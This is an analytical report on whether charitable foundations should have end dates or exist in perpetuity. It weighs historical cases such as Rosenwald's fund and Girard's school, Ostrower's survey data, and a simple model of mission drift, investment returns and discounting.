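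John Stuart Mill made a similar complaint in 1833, when he attacked making "a dead man's intentions for a single day, a rule for subsequent centuries" (quoted in Ostrower 2016, *Perpetuity or Spend-Down*). But in April 1869 The Spectator described him as insisting that a donor's educational experiment should run for a sufficient time without interference. On this view, founders have authority over their money for a limited time.

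Rosenwald brought the argument to American foundations in a 1929 *Saturday Evening Post* article, excerpted at length in JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* (1929). Before setting his time limit, he had asked experts to investigate the history of endowments, and he called their findings "discouraging in the extreme." He thought mismanagement was part of the trouble, but that it mattered less than how quickly human conditions change, which could make an admirable project useless or even "vicious."

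One of Rosenwald's examples was a trust that Bryan Mullanphy set up in St. Louis in the mid-19th century to help travelers stranded there on their way west. After railroads replaced covered wagons, the money sat unused. According to Higgins, changing the trust's purposes took seven court cases over more than 30 years. The case shows how long an obsolete purpose can tie up money, but not how common such cases are, and Rosenwald had a reason to choose the most absurd ones.

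Like Turgot, Rosenwald saw decay inside institutions. In his 1928 letter, he warned of bureaucracy and a perfunctory attitude to the work, which he thought almost every organization develops if it goes on indefinitely. In a message for his 66th birthday, which JTA reported, he complained of "bureaucratic groups of men" who become too timid in investing and spending. He accused such men of doing too little with the money, not of betraying the founder.

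Rosenwald also trusted later generations to be as humane and capable as his own, and to pay for what they needed. A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, wrote to him that he was less sure of their generosity. American foundations have since become very rich, which supports Rosenwald. Galle finds that their wealth is growing more than three times as fast as defenders of restricted spending suggested, and he argues that saving moves money from a time when it is scarce to a time when foundations will have plenty. But part of that wealth exists because earlier donors ignored Rosenwald's advice.

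In *Immortality and the Law* (2010), which Ostrower quotes, the American law professor Ray Madoff rejects the assumption that people can make intelligent decisions about how to use resources in the distant future. Her objection is strongest against narrow purposes such as Mullanphy's. According to JTA, Rosenwald gave his own fund's purpose as the "welfare of mankind," which no change in the world could make obsolete.

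### One remedy for opposite faults

After Rosenwald's article appeared, the *New York World* asked other philanthropists what they thought of it. JTA's *Warburg and Percy Straus Advocate Elasticity in Welfare Foundations* (1929) quotes the banker Felix Warburg, who agreed with Rosenwald but for a different reason. Rosenwald wanted the donor's control to end, but Warburg thought donors would have more effective control if they gave their money away while they were alive, because they could then see for themselves that it went where they intended.

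Warburg's reason later became the more popular one. *America's "Give While You Live" Philanthropist* (Granat, 2003) cites Robert Grimm, a professor of philanthropy, who thought Rosenwald's position by then appealed most to conservative donors. They had seen professionals take over foundations and move them to the left, with the Ford Foundation as the best-known example.

A closing date can satisfy both groups because it limits how long trustees can disobey a founder and how long the founder can control them. But the two arguments give a donor conflicting advice about how to run the foundation before it closes. Olin wanted to leave control with people who had known him. Rosenwald and Edwin Embree, the head of his fund, decided that no trustee except themselves could serve for more than six years in a row. A donor who fears drift would consider this reckless, since each new trustee is another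 chance for the aims to change. Rosenwald saw new trustees as a protection against bureaucracy. The advice also conflicts on the charter, which a donor like Olin should make as definite as possible and a donor like Rosenwald should leave broad.

Some other remedies reduce the risk of either control by a dead donor or mission drift, but increase the risk of the other. When the Rockefellers sought a federal charter for their foundation between 1910 and 1913, their lawyer, Starr Murphy, wanted it worded broadly so that living men could choose what the foundation would fund. Higgins quotes his claim that their wisdom "will always exceed the wisdom of any man" who is long dead. The US attorney general, George Wickersham, objected that indefinite charities had caused scandal and corruption in the Middle Ages. Congress never granted the charter, but New York State did in 1913, and many later foundations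 followed the example. Such broad wording frees trustees from a dead donor's instructions but gives the donor little protection against drift.

The legal doctrine of *cy pres* allows a court to change a donor's instructions only if they have become illegal, impracticable or impossible, and the court must then choose something close to the original purpose. This protects the donor's intentions, but it doesn't help when trustees can still carry out a purpose that no longer does much good.

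Turgot recommended voluntary subscriptions for most local needs, rather than endowments with an end date. He said such subscriptions were common in England, Scotland and Ireland. Subscribers could watch how the managers spent the money and stop paying if the managers misused it or the need ended, so subscriptions deal with both drift and obsolescence. But they work only for causes that living people want to support, and a donor with unpopular views may want an endowment because he expects few subscribers. Turgot thought the government had an undoubted right to abolish the old foundations or redirect their money.

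Some donors hold both views. In 1998, John Hunting gave his environmental foundation, the Beldon Fund, ten years to spend its money. He believed that today's donors should solve today's problems and, according to Ostrower, that perpetual foundations too often depart from the donor's intent. These two reasons are compatible while the donor is alive and can change his mind, but they conflict after his death if the trustees could still carry out his wishes and other people think they shouldn't.

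### Stephen Girard's school

Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia merchant and banker, died in 1831 and left most of his fortune to the city, chiefly to build a boarding school for poor orphans. His unusually exact will limited admission to white boys, called for a ten-foot wall around the grounds, and forbade any clergyman to enter, even as a visitor.

The school opened in 1848 and admitted only white boys for 120 years. In 1957 the US Supreme Court ruled that its public board could not refuse applicants because they were Black. A Pennsylvania court then replaced the board with private trustees, which allowed the exclusion to continue. Federal courts rejected this too, and the first Black students entered in 1968.

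Someone who wants founders obeyed would call the change to Girard's school a betrayal. Girard had stated whom he wanted to help, and Philadelphia still had poor white orphans. Nobody had discovered that he was mistaken about a fact. Another donor could have paid for a separate school for other children and left Girard's unchanged.

To someone who shares Turgot's view, the change was an improvement that came much too late. Girard's rule kept poor children out of a school in their own city because of their race, and he had no right to impose it on people not yet born. On this view, the problem was that the trustees had not drifted at all, but had loyally defended the exclusion in court for years.

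Few people today would side with the will, so most accept that a founder's wishes can lose their authority even when trustees are able to carry them out. But this case is easy because most readers share the new values, and the Pew trusts are a harder one. A reader who thinks free-market education is a waste of money may call the change there an improvement too, while a reader who values it will think the trustees took money meant for one cause and gave it to another. If readers could use the argument against the dead hand to justify any change they happened to like, it would not help them tell drift from learning.

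### How to tell drift from learning

A donor who wants obedience needs a clear record of the original aim and a rule for circumstances that nobody foresaw. One reasonable rule is to ask what the founder would decide if he knew what the trustees now know but kept his own values. If a founder endowed a leper hospital to relieve the sick, and it takes in fever patients after leprosy disappears, the change counts as learning because he would probably have agreed to it. The change at Girard's school fails the test, since it is hard to name a fact that would have made him give up the exclusion.

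This test is hard to rely on because trustees usually apply it to themselves. Higgins observes that people often sidestep even precise instructions with the best intentions, because they think they know what the donor would have wanted. A board that has drifted can easily imagine that the founder would agree with it. The test is more reliable if someone outside the board applies it, or if the founder writes down in advance what should change and when. Franklin tried the second method by allowing his trustees to spend part of the money on public works after 100 years. According to Higgins, others had already completed the projects he had in mind by then.

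A critic of the dead hand, meaning a founder's control after death, can't judge a change of purpose by the founder's values. Nor can the critic accept whatever the current trustees prefer, because every drifted board would pass. Turgot's standard was public utility, which he called "the supreme law," and the government could enforce it. That power would also let a government close a charity it merely disliked. Rosenwald relied on the judgment of living trustees, but he thought trustees tend to become timid, so he limited how long they could serve. Mill's trial period is a useful compromise because it lets people see how the founder's idea works before they decide whether to end it.

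How a change came about also matters. Sometimes people who held the old aim find a good reason to give it up. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity, raised money to fight polio, and Jonas Salk's vaccine came into use in 1955. Three years later the charity turned to birth defects, and it still exists as the March of Dimes. Its leaders may have wanted to keep their organization alive, but donors could understand why it needed a new aim.

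In other cases the purpose changes because the people who would have objected die or retire, without anyone changing their mind. The shift at the Pew trusts looks more like this kind of replacement than persuasion. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the new aim is worse. Societies sometimes abandon a bad idea only when a generation grows up that never believed it, and Girard's school began admitting the students its trustees had excluded without those trustees being persuaded.

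## How often do institutions drift, and do those with an end date drift less?

There are no reliable statistics on how often foundations abandon their founders' purposes. Ostrower came closest to comparing drift in foundations with and without an end date. She asked foundations how much weight they give to their donors' wishes, and those that planned to close gave them more. But she measured attitudes rather than drift, and the end date may not have caused the difference.

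### What Ostrower found

Her figures come from the 2003 survey of staffed foundations, which was mainly about what makes a foundation effective. It included 70 foundations that planned to close, 650 that planned to be perpetual, and 135 that had not decided. One question was about how important it was to follow the founding donor's wishes.

Among foundations whose donor had died, 91 percent of limited-life ones called this very important, compared with 65 percent of perpetual ones. The gap remained after Ostrower controlled for foundation size and age. Among those whose donor was still alive, she found no statistically significant difference.

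The survey also asked how foundations had chosen their grants over the previous two years. Among those whose donor had died, 58 percent of the limited-life foundations said the donor's interests had been a very important criterion, compared with 37 percent of the perpetual ones. These answers are closer to evidence of conduct, though they are still self-reported. However, Ostrower reports in an endnote that the two kinds of foundation did not differ in how much importance they gave the founding donor when they set the priorities of their grant programs. This weakens the case for an end date, because a change of purpose would probably show up first in the choice of programs.

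In 2007 and 2008 Ostrower interviewed 31 board heads and chief executives at 29 of the foundations, of which 19 had planned to close and ten had been undecided. She started with the largest and worked down to those with $20 million, so she left out the smallest foundations, which were the most likely to plan an end. Over a third of the people she asked said planning to close had no influence on them. Most thought it had not changed what they funded or how, apart from letting them give more. One person who had been involved with two limited-life foundations said you couldn't tell them from other foundations by their grants. A few trustees had looked for ways around the closing date.

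### Why the end date may not be the cause

A high rating is weak evidence that a board hasn't drifted, because a board that has drifted can easily imagine that the donor would agree with it. A low rating doesn't prove drift either if the donor never expressed any wishes.

Foundations can also forget their own history. Ostrower contacted 22 that had said in the survey they were undecided about how long to operate. Eight replied that they planned to be perpetual and didn't remember ever doubting it. She thinks turnover among staff and trustees may explain some of these answers. Foundations may lose track of even this basic question within five years, so their reports of how closely they follow a donor who died decades ago deserve some caution.

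The figures of 91 and 58 percent also describe only about 35 foundations, because half of the limited-life foundations had a living donor. If these 35 had answered as the perpetual foundations did, about nine fewer would have called the donor's wishes very important, and about seven fewer would have said the same of the donor's interests when choosing grants. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true differences could be much smaller or larger.

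The most serious problem is that foundations choose whether to have an end date. A donor who cares a lot about obedience is more likely to set one, and probably also more likely to pick loyal trustees and give them clear instructions. The foundation would then stay closer to the donor's wishes even if the end date had no effect.

The lack of a difference while donors are alive does not rule out the objection that donors who choose a limited life simply care more about their wishes. Any living donor can complain, which may make foundations of both kinds pay attention. Differences in how firmly donors wanted their trustees to obey them might therefore appear only after their deaths.

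Trustees often choose the end date too. In seven of the 22 limited-life foundations that Ostrower interviewed, the decision came from a child, a surviving spouse or a trustee outside the family. *Limited-life foundations: the anatomy of a philanthropic movement* (Mossu and Grant-Poitras, 2025) cites a 2008 survey of family foundations in which 74 percent of those spending down had decided to do so after they were founded.

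Two of Ostrower's cases show how this could distort the comparison. At one foundation, the head of the board sensed that it might move away from the donor's intent and led the other trustees in deciding to close it. At another, a trustee proposed closing for the same reason, but colleagues who had never known the donor rejected the idea. The trustee suspected that they enjoyed the prestige of sitting on the board. If these cases are typical, boards that are more devoted to the donor are more likely to close their foundations. A survey would then find more devotion among limited-life foundations even if end dates did not increase it.

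A better survey would still test only part of the argument for a time limit. An end date might make trustees more faithful while the foundation is open, as Piereson believed it did at the Olin Foundation. Or it might leave their behavior unchanged and close the foundation before most of the drift happens. Ostrower's comparison addresses the first possibility, since she looked only at foundations that were still open and allowed for differences in age. Estimating how much drift an early closing avoids requires knowing how quickly perpetual foundations drift.

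### Attempts to estimate the rate

Philip Trammell, an economics researcher at Oxford, gave a "very tentative" drift rate of 0.5 percent a year in a podcast interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…*). He had taken what he called a cursory look at foundations and other institutions from the past thousand years, most of them from the last few hundred. He argues that philanthropists should consider investing their money for a century or more before spending it, a plan that fails if the people in charge of the money change its purpose too soon.

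A drift rate is the chance that an institution still on its mission leaves it in a given year. If the rate stays constant at *r*, the share of institutions still on their mission after *t* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, and half have left after roughly 0.693/*r* years. At 0.5 percent a year, this half-life is about 139 years. Trammell also said that these institutions tend to last about 200 years before he would consider them to have drifted. That is consistent with a 139-year half-life, because a few very long-lived institutions pull the average above it.

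Critics of long-term saving have argued that the historical rate of drift is higher than 2 percent a year, mainly because they have the impression that few charities or religious bodies founded on definite values still held them a century later. At 2 percent a year, half of institutions would have drifted after about 35 years. After 100 years, 13 out of 100 would still be on their mission, compared with 61 out of 100 at Trammell's rate.

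Both figures are estimates. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he had no statistics and hadn't written up his estimate, and the critics haven't counted cases either. Trammell considered only institutions that were intended to last a long time and had fairly well-defined values. He left out family trusts, which he thought had done quite badly, because the kind of fund he had in mind would be unlike them. His figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a donor who plans to leave a foundation to relatives with vague instructions.

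In another respect, Trammell's figure may be too high as a rate of drift, because it also counts expropriation, the seizure of an institution's assets. Trammell thinks the *waqfs*, charitable endowments under Islamic law that in some cases paid for schools or soup kitchens, carried out their missions well enough until expropriation or the First World War ended them. A soup kitchen that a government takes over hasn't drifted, though its founder has still lost the money.

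It is also unclear what should count as drift. One of Trammell's examples is ScotsCare, a charity that has helped poor Scots in London for about four centuries. Trammell couldn't tell whether its founder cared about Scots in particular, in which case the charity is still faithful, or wanted to help whoever was poorest, in which case it may have kept to his words but lost his purpose. Trammell also thought the Rockefeller Foundation had kept to its mission, whereas Higgins used the Rockefellers to show that even a founder's son may hold different views. Rockefeller's charter is so broad that either judgment is easy to defend.

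A single rate also implies that the danger is the same every year. The argument for an end date depends on the danger being low while the founder's friends are in charge and rising as they leave. In that case, an average over several centuries is a poor estimate of the danger during the 25 years or so that Olin had in mind. The danger could instead be greatest at the start, before a foundation has settled habits. The Ford Foundation, for example, took up new aims within a few years of its founders' deaths and then stayed fairly close to those aims.

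### Is drift inevitable?

Many of the donors and trustees Ostrower interviewed thought a perpetual foundation would inevitably stop following its donor's intent. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Warnings from donors on perpetual philanthropy* (2021) makes a weaker claim, that even a well-chosen board provides no firm legal barrier to significant drift, which means only that drift is possible.

The same organization presents the Duke Endowment, which James B. Duke created in 1924, as a perpetual foundation that maintains its donor's intent. Its other examples are the Bradley Foundation in Wisconsin, the Weinberg Foundation in Maryland and the Foellinger Foundation in Indiana. Advocates of donor intent are usually quick to complain of drift, so if they are satisfied with these foundations, that is some evidence that a foundation can stay faithful for decades after its donor's death. But a list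 of successes doesn't show how common success is, and an outsider might judge these foundations differently.

If the yearly rate of drift never falls to zero, every institution that lasts long enough will drift. This is not a great threat to a donor who plans in decades. At Trammell's rate, about one institution in 20 would still be on its mission after 600 years.

Drift may also be reversible, which these calculations ignore. The usual example is the Daniels Fund, a perpetual foundation in Denver that the cable television businessman Bill Daniels endowed. After he died in 2000, the fund began to move away from his aims, and its board brought it back. This is probably easier while some trustees still remember the founder, so we can't infer from this case whether a board could do the same after 50 years.

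Medieval religious orders had more trouble keeping to their purpose. In Trammell's account, orders that began with strict vows of poverty often had palaces 200 years later. Reformers then set up new branches to return to the simplicity of the early church. The original purpose survived in these branches, but the money donated to support it stayed with the old ones.

All these examples come from a biased sample. Many charities that collapsed or lost their money left few records, so the old institutions people remember are disproportionately the stable ones. Trammell agreed with his interviewers that historical stock returns look better if one ignores the markets that were wiped out, and his list of institutions probably has the same flaw.

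Well-known cases of drift are unrepresentative too, because newspapers cover disputes like Henry Ford II's complaint, which made a front page, but rarely report that a foundation has funded the same hospital for 60 years. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Counting surviving institutions would not solve the problem, because some, like the March of Dimes, survived by changing their purpose.

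### How many foundations plan to close

In surveys from the early 1980s to 2008, about a tenth of US foundations planned to close. Ostrower cites a figure of 10 percent from the early 1980s and found 8 percent herself in 2003. Mossu and Grant-Poitras cite a 2008 survey of 1,074 family foundations, in which 11.6 percent were closing, 62.9 percent planned to be perpetual and 25.4 percent were undecided.

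The recent rise to 13 percent that Dale reports among family foundations is the best evidence that limited life is becoming more popular, because it compares the same kind of foundation at two dates. The older surveys are hard to compare with it because some covered all types of foundation and others only family ones, and because a foundation can plan to close without yet spending down.

The much larger change in a 2014 survey of 341 family foundations is probably exaggerated. According to Mossu and Grant-Poitras, 19 percent of the foundations created after 2010 planned to close, compared with 3 percent of those created before 1970. But many foundations that started before 1970 with an end date would have closed by 2014, so the old foundations left to survey were bound to be mostly perpetual. Ostrower gives a similar warning about her own sample, in which the limited-life foundations were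 on average 11 years younger.

Foundations also close for reasons unrelated to drift. Mossu and Grant-Poitras find that the most common motive is the founder's wishes and beliefs, including the fear of drift. They also list the hope of having a greater effect, family difficulties, emergencies, a completed mission and a lack of money. Dale puts more weight on the urgency of problems such as climate change. She also reports talk among donors that younger relatives may not want to run a family foundation.

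Foundations close for very different reasons. The Ivey Foundation in Toronto is spending all its money by 2027 to speed up Canada's move to cleaner energy. The Kirsch Foundation in Silicon Valley never meant to close so soon, but it had 90 percent of its assets in technology shares when the dot-com bubble burst, and it ran out of money within ten years of its founding.

### What would settle the question

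Foundations that close for such reasons would make a fairer test of end dates than those whose donors feared drift, because their end date is weaker evidence of how loyal their trustees already were. The comparison would still be imperfect, since a board in a hurry to slow climate change may differ from a perpetual board in many other ways. Assigning end dates at random would remove this problem, but donors are unlikely to agree to it.

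A good study would begin with every foundation created in a certain period, including those that have since closed. Mossu and Grant-Poitras mention a Duke University center that has identified 74 closed US foundations, some dating from the 1910s and 1920s. For each foundation, the researchers would write down the donor's aims before looking at any later grants. They could use the charter, the donor's letters and the grants the donor approved while alive. If these sources showed no clear aim, as might be the case with Ford, the researchers would have to leave the foundation out.

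Judges with different political views would then compare each year's grants with those aims, without knowing which foundations had an end date. Much of the data already exists, because US private foundations list their grants in their annual tax returns. The researchers would count years from the donor's death, not from the founding, because they want to measure drift after the donor can no longer object. They would stop counting when a foundation closed, so that the years after closure weren't recorded as years without drift.

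Such a study would need far more than Ostrower's 35 or so limited-life foundations whose donors have died. At a drift rate of 0.5 percent a year, only about three of them would drift in 20 years, too few to show whether an end date made a difference. Estimating the rate for perpetual foundations would be easier. Among 650 of them, about 60 would drift in that time at Trammell's rate, and more than 200 at 2 percent a year. That difference is large enough to detect even if the judges made many mistakes.

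## How much drift does a time limit avoid, and what does it cost?

An end date is worth much more to a donor if foundations drift at 2 percent a year than if they drift at 0.5 percent, and nobody knows which guess is closer. This report's own simple model, below, shows how much the difference matters and which assumptions the case for an end date depends on. It can't show how real foundations behave.

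### What an end date changes

Suppose that a foundation has the same chance of drifting at every moment and never returns to its mission afterward. If the drift rate is *h*, the chance that it is still on its mission after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718. (The yearly formula in the previous section gives almost the same results.)

In this model, an end date leaves the drift rate unchanged and only removes the later years, when the board is more likely to have drifted already.

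Whether removing those years helps depends on what a drifted board would do in them. Suppose for now that closing frees no money to spend earlier, and count a year of faithful work as worth 1 to the founder. If a drifted year is worth 0, the founder gains nothing by closing the foundation, because the board might still be faithful, and letting it continue does no harm if it isn't.

If a drifted year does harm *c*, the founder should eventually want the foundation closed. The expected value of year *t* is *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup> − *c*(1 − *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>), the chance of a good year minus the harm times the chance of a drifted one. The best end date is when this value falls to zero, at *t* = ln((1 + *c*)/*c*)/*h*.

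If a drifted year undoes one good year (*c* = 1), the best time limit is the half-life, about 35 years at a drift rate of 2 percent and 139 years at 0.5 percent. If a drifted year does only a tenth as much harm, the best limit is 120 years even at the 2 percent rate.

A limit as short as Olin's, about 25 years, is hard to justify by the drift it avoids. If the chance of drift is 2 percent a year, that limit is the best choice only if a drifted year does about one and a half times as much harm as a good year does good. At 0.5 percent, the harm would have to be seven and a half times as large. A donor like J. Howard Pew might believe drift would be that harmful if he expected later trustees to fund the causes he opposed. Someone who endows a hospital probably wouldn't, because if the trustees changed their minds, the money would still help patients at some other hospital.

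### Spending the money sooner

However, closing a foundation does release its money, which is a better argument for an end date. The trustees can give the money away while they are still likely to be faithful to the foundation's mission.

Suppose a foundation starts with $100 million, earns 5 percent a year after inflation, and makes grants of constant real value. It can give $5 million a year forever, or about $7 million a year for 25 years and then close with nothing left. One of Ostrower's interviewees reported a similar increase, saying that planning to close let the foundation spend "one-third more dollars."

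The two streams of grants are easier to compare as present values. A grant's present value is the sum someone would have to invest today to pay for it. At 5 percent, a grant in year *t* has a present value of *e*<sup>−0.05*t*</sup> times its amount. Each foundation's grants have a total present value of $100 million.

The share of the fortune that serves the founder's purpose is the sum of all grants, each multiplied by the chance that the foundation is still on its mission. For the perpetual foundation, this share is 0.05/(0.05 + *h*), or 71 percent at a drift rate of 2 percent. For a foundation that closes after *T* years, the share is that fraction times (1 − *e*<sup>−(0.05 + *h*)*T*</sup>)/(1 − *e*<sup>−0.05*T*</sup>). With a 25-year limit, this factor is about 1.16, which raises the share to 83 percent.

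| End date | Yearly grants from $100 million | Share on mission at 0.5% drift | Share on mission at 2% drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.0 million | 91% | 71% |
| 50 years | $5.4 million | 93% | 75% |
| 25 years | $7.0 million | 95% | 83% |
| 10 years | $12.7 million | 98% | 91% |

Before rounding, a 25-year limit saves about 11 percent of the fortune from drift at the higher rate and about 4 percent at the lower one. The gains are modest because most of the present value comes from the early decades, when both foundations are probably still faithful to their missions. They would be about twice as large for a donor who thinks a drifted grant does as much harm as a faithful one does good, because the limit avoids the harm as well as the waste.

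The gain also depends on investment returns. Galle reports that earlier studies put foundations' real returns at 5 to 6 percent a year, but he claims, based on tax data, that foundations earn about twice as much. If the return and the discount rate were both 10 percent, the 25-year limit would save only about 3 percent of the fortune, even at the higher drift rate.

### Does a later grant count for less?

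In these calculations, a grant of $100 in 14 years counts for about as much as $50 today. Klausner (2003), a law professor at Stanford, objects in *When Time Isn't Money* to valuing charitable grants this way, as an investor would. He was responding to consultants at McKinsey who wanted foundations to spend faster. At 15 percent, one of the two discount rates they used, a soup kitchen that serves three meals a day for a year 48 years from now is worth one and a half meals today. Klausner sees no reason why people's hunger should matter less because they live later.

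If later grants count fully, the perpetual foundation does better instead. At a drift rate of 2 percent, it can expect to spend $250 million on its mission in the long run, compared with $138 million for the 25-year foundation. At 0.5 percent, the figures are $1 billion and $165 million. Some of the perpetual foundation's money goes to other purposes, but its rate of investment growth is higher than its drift rate.

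More generally, a perpetual foundation does better in this model than one with a time limit of any length whenever the drift rate and the discount rate add up to less than the return on investments. With a 5 percent return and 2 percent drift, a donor should prefer an end date only if he discounts later grants by more than 3 percent a year. With 0.5 percent drift, that threshold rises to 4.5 percent. So a donor who accepts the critics' high estimate of drift can still have good reason to choose perpetuity.

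This result assumes that drifted grants do neither good nor harm. If they do any harm, and later years count as much as earlier ones, a foundation that never closes should expect to eventually do more harm than good.

Defenders of perpetuity often point to how much a lasting foundation can give away. Inside Philanthropy's *In Defense of the Forever Foundation* reports that Henry and Edsel Ford left the equivalent of about $4 billion, and that the Ford Foundation has since made grants worth well over $50 billion in today's dollars and still has about $16 billion. But that total includes the grants Henry Ford II complained about, so it can't reassure a donor who fears drift. It also gives a dollar granted in 2020 the same weight as one granted in 1950, and whether they deserve equal weight is in dispute.

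The Jessie Ball duPont Fund shows more clearly what perpetuity achieves. According to GrantStation's *Is It Time to Kill the Golden Goose?*, the Council on Foundations, a trade association, cited the fund's growth from $40 million in 1970 to $267 million. US consumer prices rose nearly sevenfold between 1970 and 2020, so the fund had roughly kept its real value while making grants for half a century.

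Klausner says it "would make no sense" for foundations to save forever. He thinks a later grant can be worth less for reasons other than its date. Some problems are cheaper to solve early, and a group that wants to preserve open land will have less land to choose from if it waits. Future generations may also be richer and have more donors to help them. He sees no problem with foundations spending all their money and closing as new ones take their place.

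Galle thinks these reasons usually favor spending now. He argues that even a short project can have lasting effects. A grant for hospice care mostly helps people who are dying today, but if the hospice discovers a better way to care for them, others can use it for decades. He also found that foundations' wealth grew about 18 percent a year after inflation, before any spending, but if foundations fund their best projects first, the extra money will go to less valuable ones.

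The right discount rate depends on the cause. Inside Philanthropy's *In Defense of Perpetuity, Part Two* concedes that the big foundations of the mid-20th century should have spent heavily on climate change decades ago. A donor who supports an orchestra has less reason to spend quickly, though Klausner notes that future music lovers may be better able to pay for their own concerts.

Klausner also leaves out drift, because he assumes only that the money will keep serving some charitable purpose. Franklin's patience had mixed results. He left money to both Boston and Philadelphia, and projected that each city would have about $9 million after 200 years. By 1990, Boston's fund had $5 million and Philadelphia's had $2.25 million. Both had spent most of their money at the halfway point. Some of Philadelphia's money now pays for scholarships for students entering trades and crafts, which is fairly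 close to what Franklin wanted.

### If the danger changes over time

An end date works better if drift happens mainly when one generation of trustees replaces another. Suppose the whole board changes every 25 years, with a 25 percent chance of drift each time. A foundation that closes when its first trustees leave spends all its money on its mission, compared with 91 percent for a perpetual one. One that closes when the second generation leaves spends 94 percent, so most of the benefit comes from closing before the first change. Real trustees leave one at a time, so a limit of one generation would prevent most of this drift but not all of it.

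The first handover, from donor to children, may carry less risk of drift than later ones. In Bridgespan's *The Philanthropist's Dilemma*, Carrie Avery, the third-generation president of the Durfee Foundation, says that donors and their children usually share similar values because they have lived together, while later generations have different views. If she is right, William Simon took only a small risk by letting his foundation run for his children's lifetimes.

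An end date is less useful if some foundations are less likely to drift than others. Suppose half of them have a 4 percent chance of drifting each year and the other half never drift. The average rate among foundations still on their mission starts at 2 percent, then falls to about 1 percent after 25 years and 0.5 percent after 50, because most of the drift-prone ones have already drifted. Of 100 foundations, 68 would still be on their mission after 25 years, and 50 of those would never drift even without an end date.

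A 25-year limit for all 100 foundations would close those 50 without preventing any drift in them. It would save about 7 percent of the total fortune, all from the weaker half. The donor can't tell at the start which half his foundation belongs to, and by the time its record gives some indication, a 25-year foundation is about to close.

### What a foundation gives up by closing

The model leaves out most of the drawbacks of closing. Lower investment returns are the easiest to add. In Ostrower's survey, 24 percent of limited-life foundations said they did an excellent job of managing their assets, compared with 37 percent of perpetual ones. Her interviewees explained that they had to move into safer investments as the end approached because they would have no time to recover from a loss. *The Work of a Lifetime* (2023), by the investment consultancy Cambridge Associates, recommends changing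 the investments in three phases.

This cost is small if the trustees become cautious only near the end. If the 25-year foundation earns 3 percent instead of 5 in its last ten years, the share on mission at 2 percent drift falls from 83 to 81 percent. But if caution lowers its return by one percentage point throughout its life, the share falls to 75 percent. At 0.5 percent drift, the same loss would leave the share at 86 percent, below the 91 percent a perpetual foundation achieves, so trustees who are cautious from the start could lose more money than drift would have diverted.

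A more serious difficulty is that some problems take longer to address than a time limit allows. One foundation in Ostrower's study decided against working in an area because it couldn't have an effect there before it closed. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Should Every Foundation Sunset?* (2025), Romanita Hairston, who runs a perpetual trust, suggests matching a foundation's lifespan to its purpose. She thinks building research capacity or supporting democratic institutions may need a lasting funder, while a chance to influence a major law may justify spending everything. The article also notes that a perpetual foundation can keep supporting a cause after the public has lost interest.

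A foundation that spends its money now also has to act on what people know now. In 2003, when the Gates Foundation was spending only about 5 percent a year, Klausner reported that Bill Gates had promised to pay for distributing an AIDS vaccine once one existed, even if that used up the whole endowment. Spending the money then might do far more good than spending it earlier on weaker treatments. Galle accepts that waiting can be valuable in this way but argues that this can't justify waiting indefinitely, because good opportunities also disappear. He adds that Gates could have avoided handing the money to managers who might want something else by keeping it himself until the right project appeared, but this works only while the donor is alive.

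The Council on Foundations argues that savings also help in emergencies. It said that if the government had forced foundations to spend more after the September 11 attacks or the 2008 recession, they would have had less to give during the COVID-19 pandemic. This would be a good argument for perpetuity if foundations spent more in emergencies, but Galle finds that they spend slightly less when their home states are in recession.

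Closing also breaks up a staff that may have taken decades to learn its field. Fleishman values large foundations partly because they can try several solutions to a problem and back the one that works. Philanthropy Daily quotes his warning that if donors limit their foundations' lives, "America will be at risk of losing its capacity" to build strong civic organizations. Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, argues that a foundation's knowledge depends on its people and their working relationships, which would be hard to replace.

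Galle replies that this is a reason to keep the institution, not the original money. A foundation could spend its founder's fortune and raise more from others, as most charities do. In his data, a third of private foundations received new gifts after their first recorded year, though the largest and oldest mostly didn't. But fundraising would put the foundation under pressure to please supporters, which an endowment mostly prevents, so an end date for the original money would do little to keep the institution on its mission.

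Some defenders of perpetuity think drift can be a benefit. Inside Philanthropy welcomes the way Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie moved toward more progressive grants, and argues that such foundations can balance the power of living donors. Fleishman, according to Galle, values foundations because they let the values of past generations balance those of the present. These defenses conflict, since a foundation can't represent its founder's generation if it has adopted the views of a later one. A donor who agrees with Inside Philanthropy doesn't need an end date to prevent drift, while one who agrees with Fleishman needs some assurance that the trustees will remain faithful to the founder.

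The disadvantage that Ostrower's interviewees mentioned most often was the loss to the organizations they supported. One foundation, a major funder in its field, expected "a huge ripple effect" when it closed. Another feared that some small charities would have to shut down because its region had no other large foundation. The National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Considering the Question of Perpetuity* (1999) reports that John Hunting of the Beldon Fund thought new fortunes would replace the foundations that closed. That may be true nationally, but it doesn't help a charity in a town without new fortunes.

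The pressure to spend can also lead to worse grants. One of Ostrower's interviewees admitted that it had led to some poor decisions, and she found signs that closing foundations favor large, established organizations that can absorb a lot of money. Others said the deadline made them focus. Careful planning might reduce the waste, but more than half of the people she interviewed had done none. One donor left spending rules so badly written that the trustees would have had to give away the whole endowment in a single day.

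Some closing foundations protect the charities they support by endowing them. One interviewee saw little difference between this and staying open. If he gave part of the foundation's portfolio to a university, he said, "the portfolio goes on forever," and the foundation was only a skin around its people and money. But a university's trustees can also change their aims, and they promised the founder nothing beyond the terms of the gift. A time limit prevents later drift only for money that has been spent, so a donor who closes his foundation by endowing others has moved the risk of drift to boards he didn't choose.

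## What stops a drifting institution from cancelling its end date, and what are the alternatives?

An end date protects a foundation's money from drift only if the foundation closes on time. But the date is one of the founder's wishes, and trustees who no longer care about the founder's cause have little reason to respect it. Closing would also end the trustees' positions and their staff's jobs. So the foundations that have drifted furthest are probably the most likely to stay open past their end dates.

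Adding more rules doesn't remove the problem, because each safeguard needs another to protect it. A founder could write the end date into the charter and forbid the board to change it. But Mayer (2003), in *Donor Intent*, a lawyer's guide for founders, points out that an unscrupulous board could delete the restriction on amendments and then change whatever it protected. The founder could appoint a guardian to prevent this, but the guardian will eventually retire, and the successor may not share the founder's aims.

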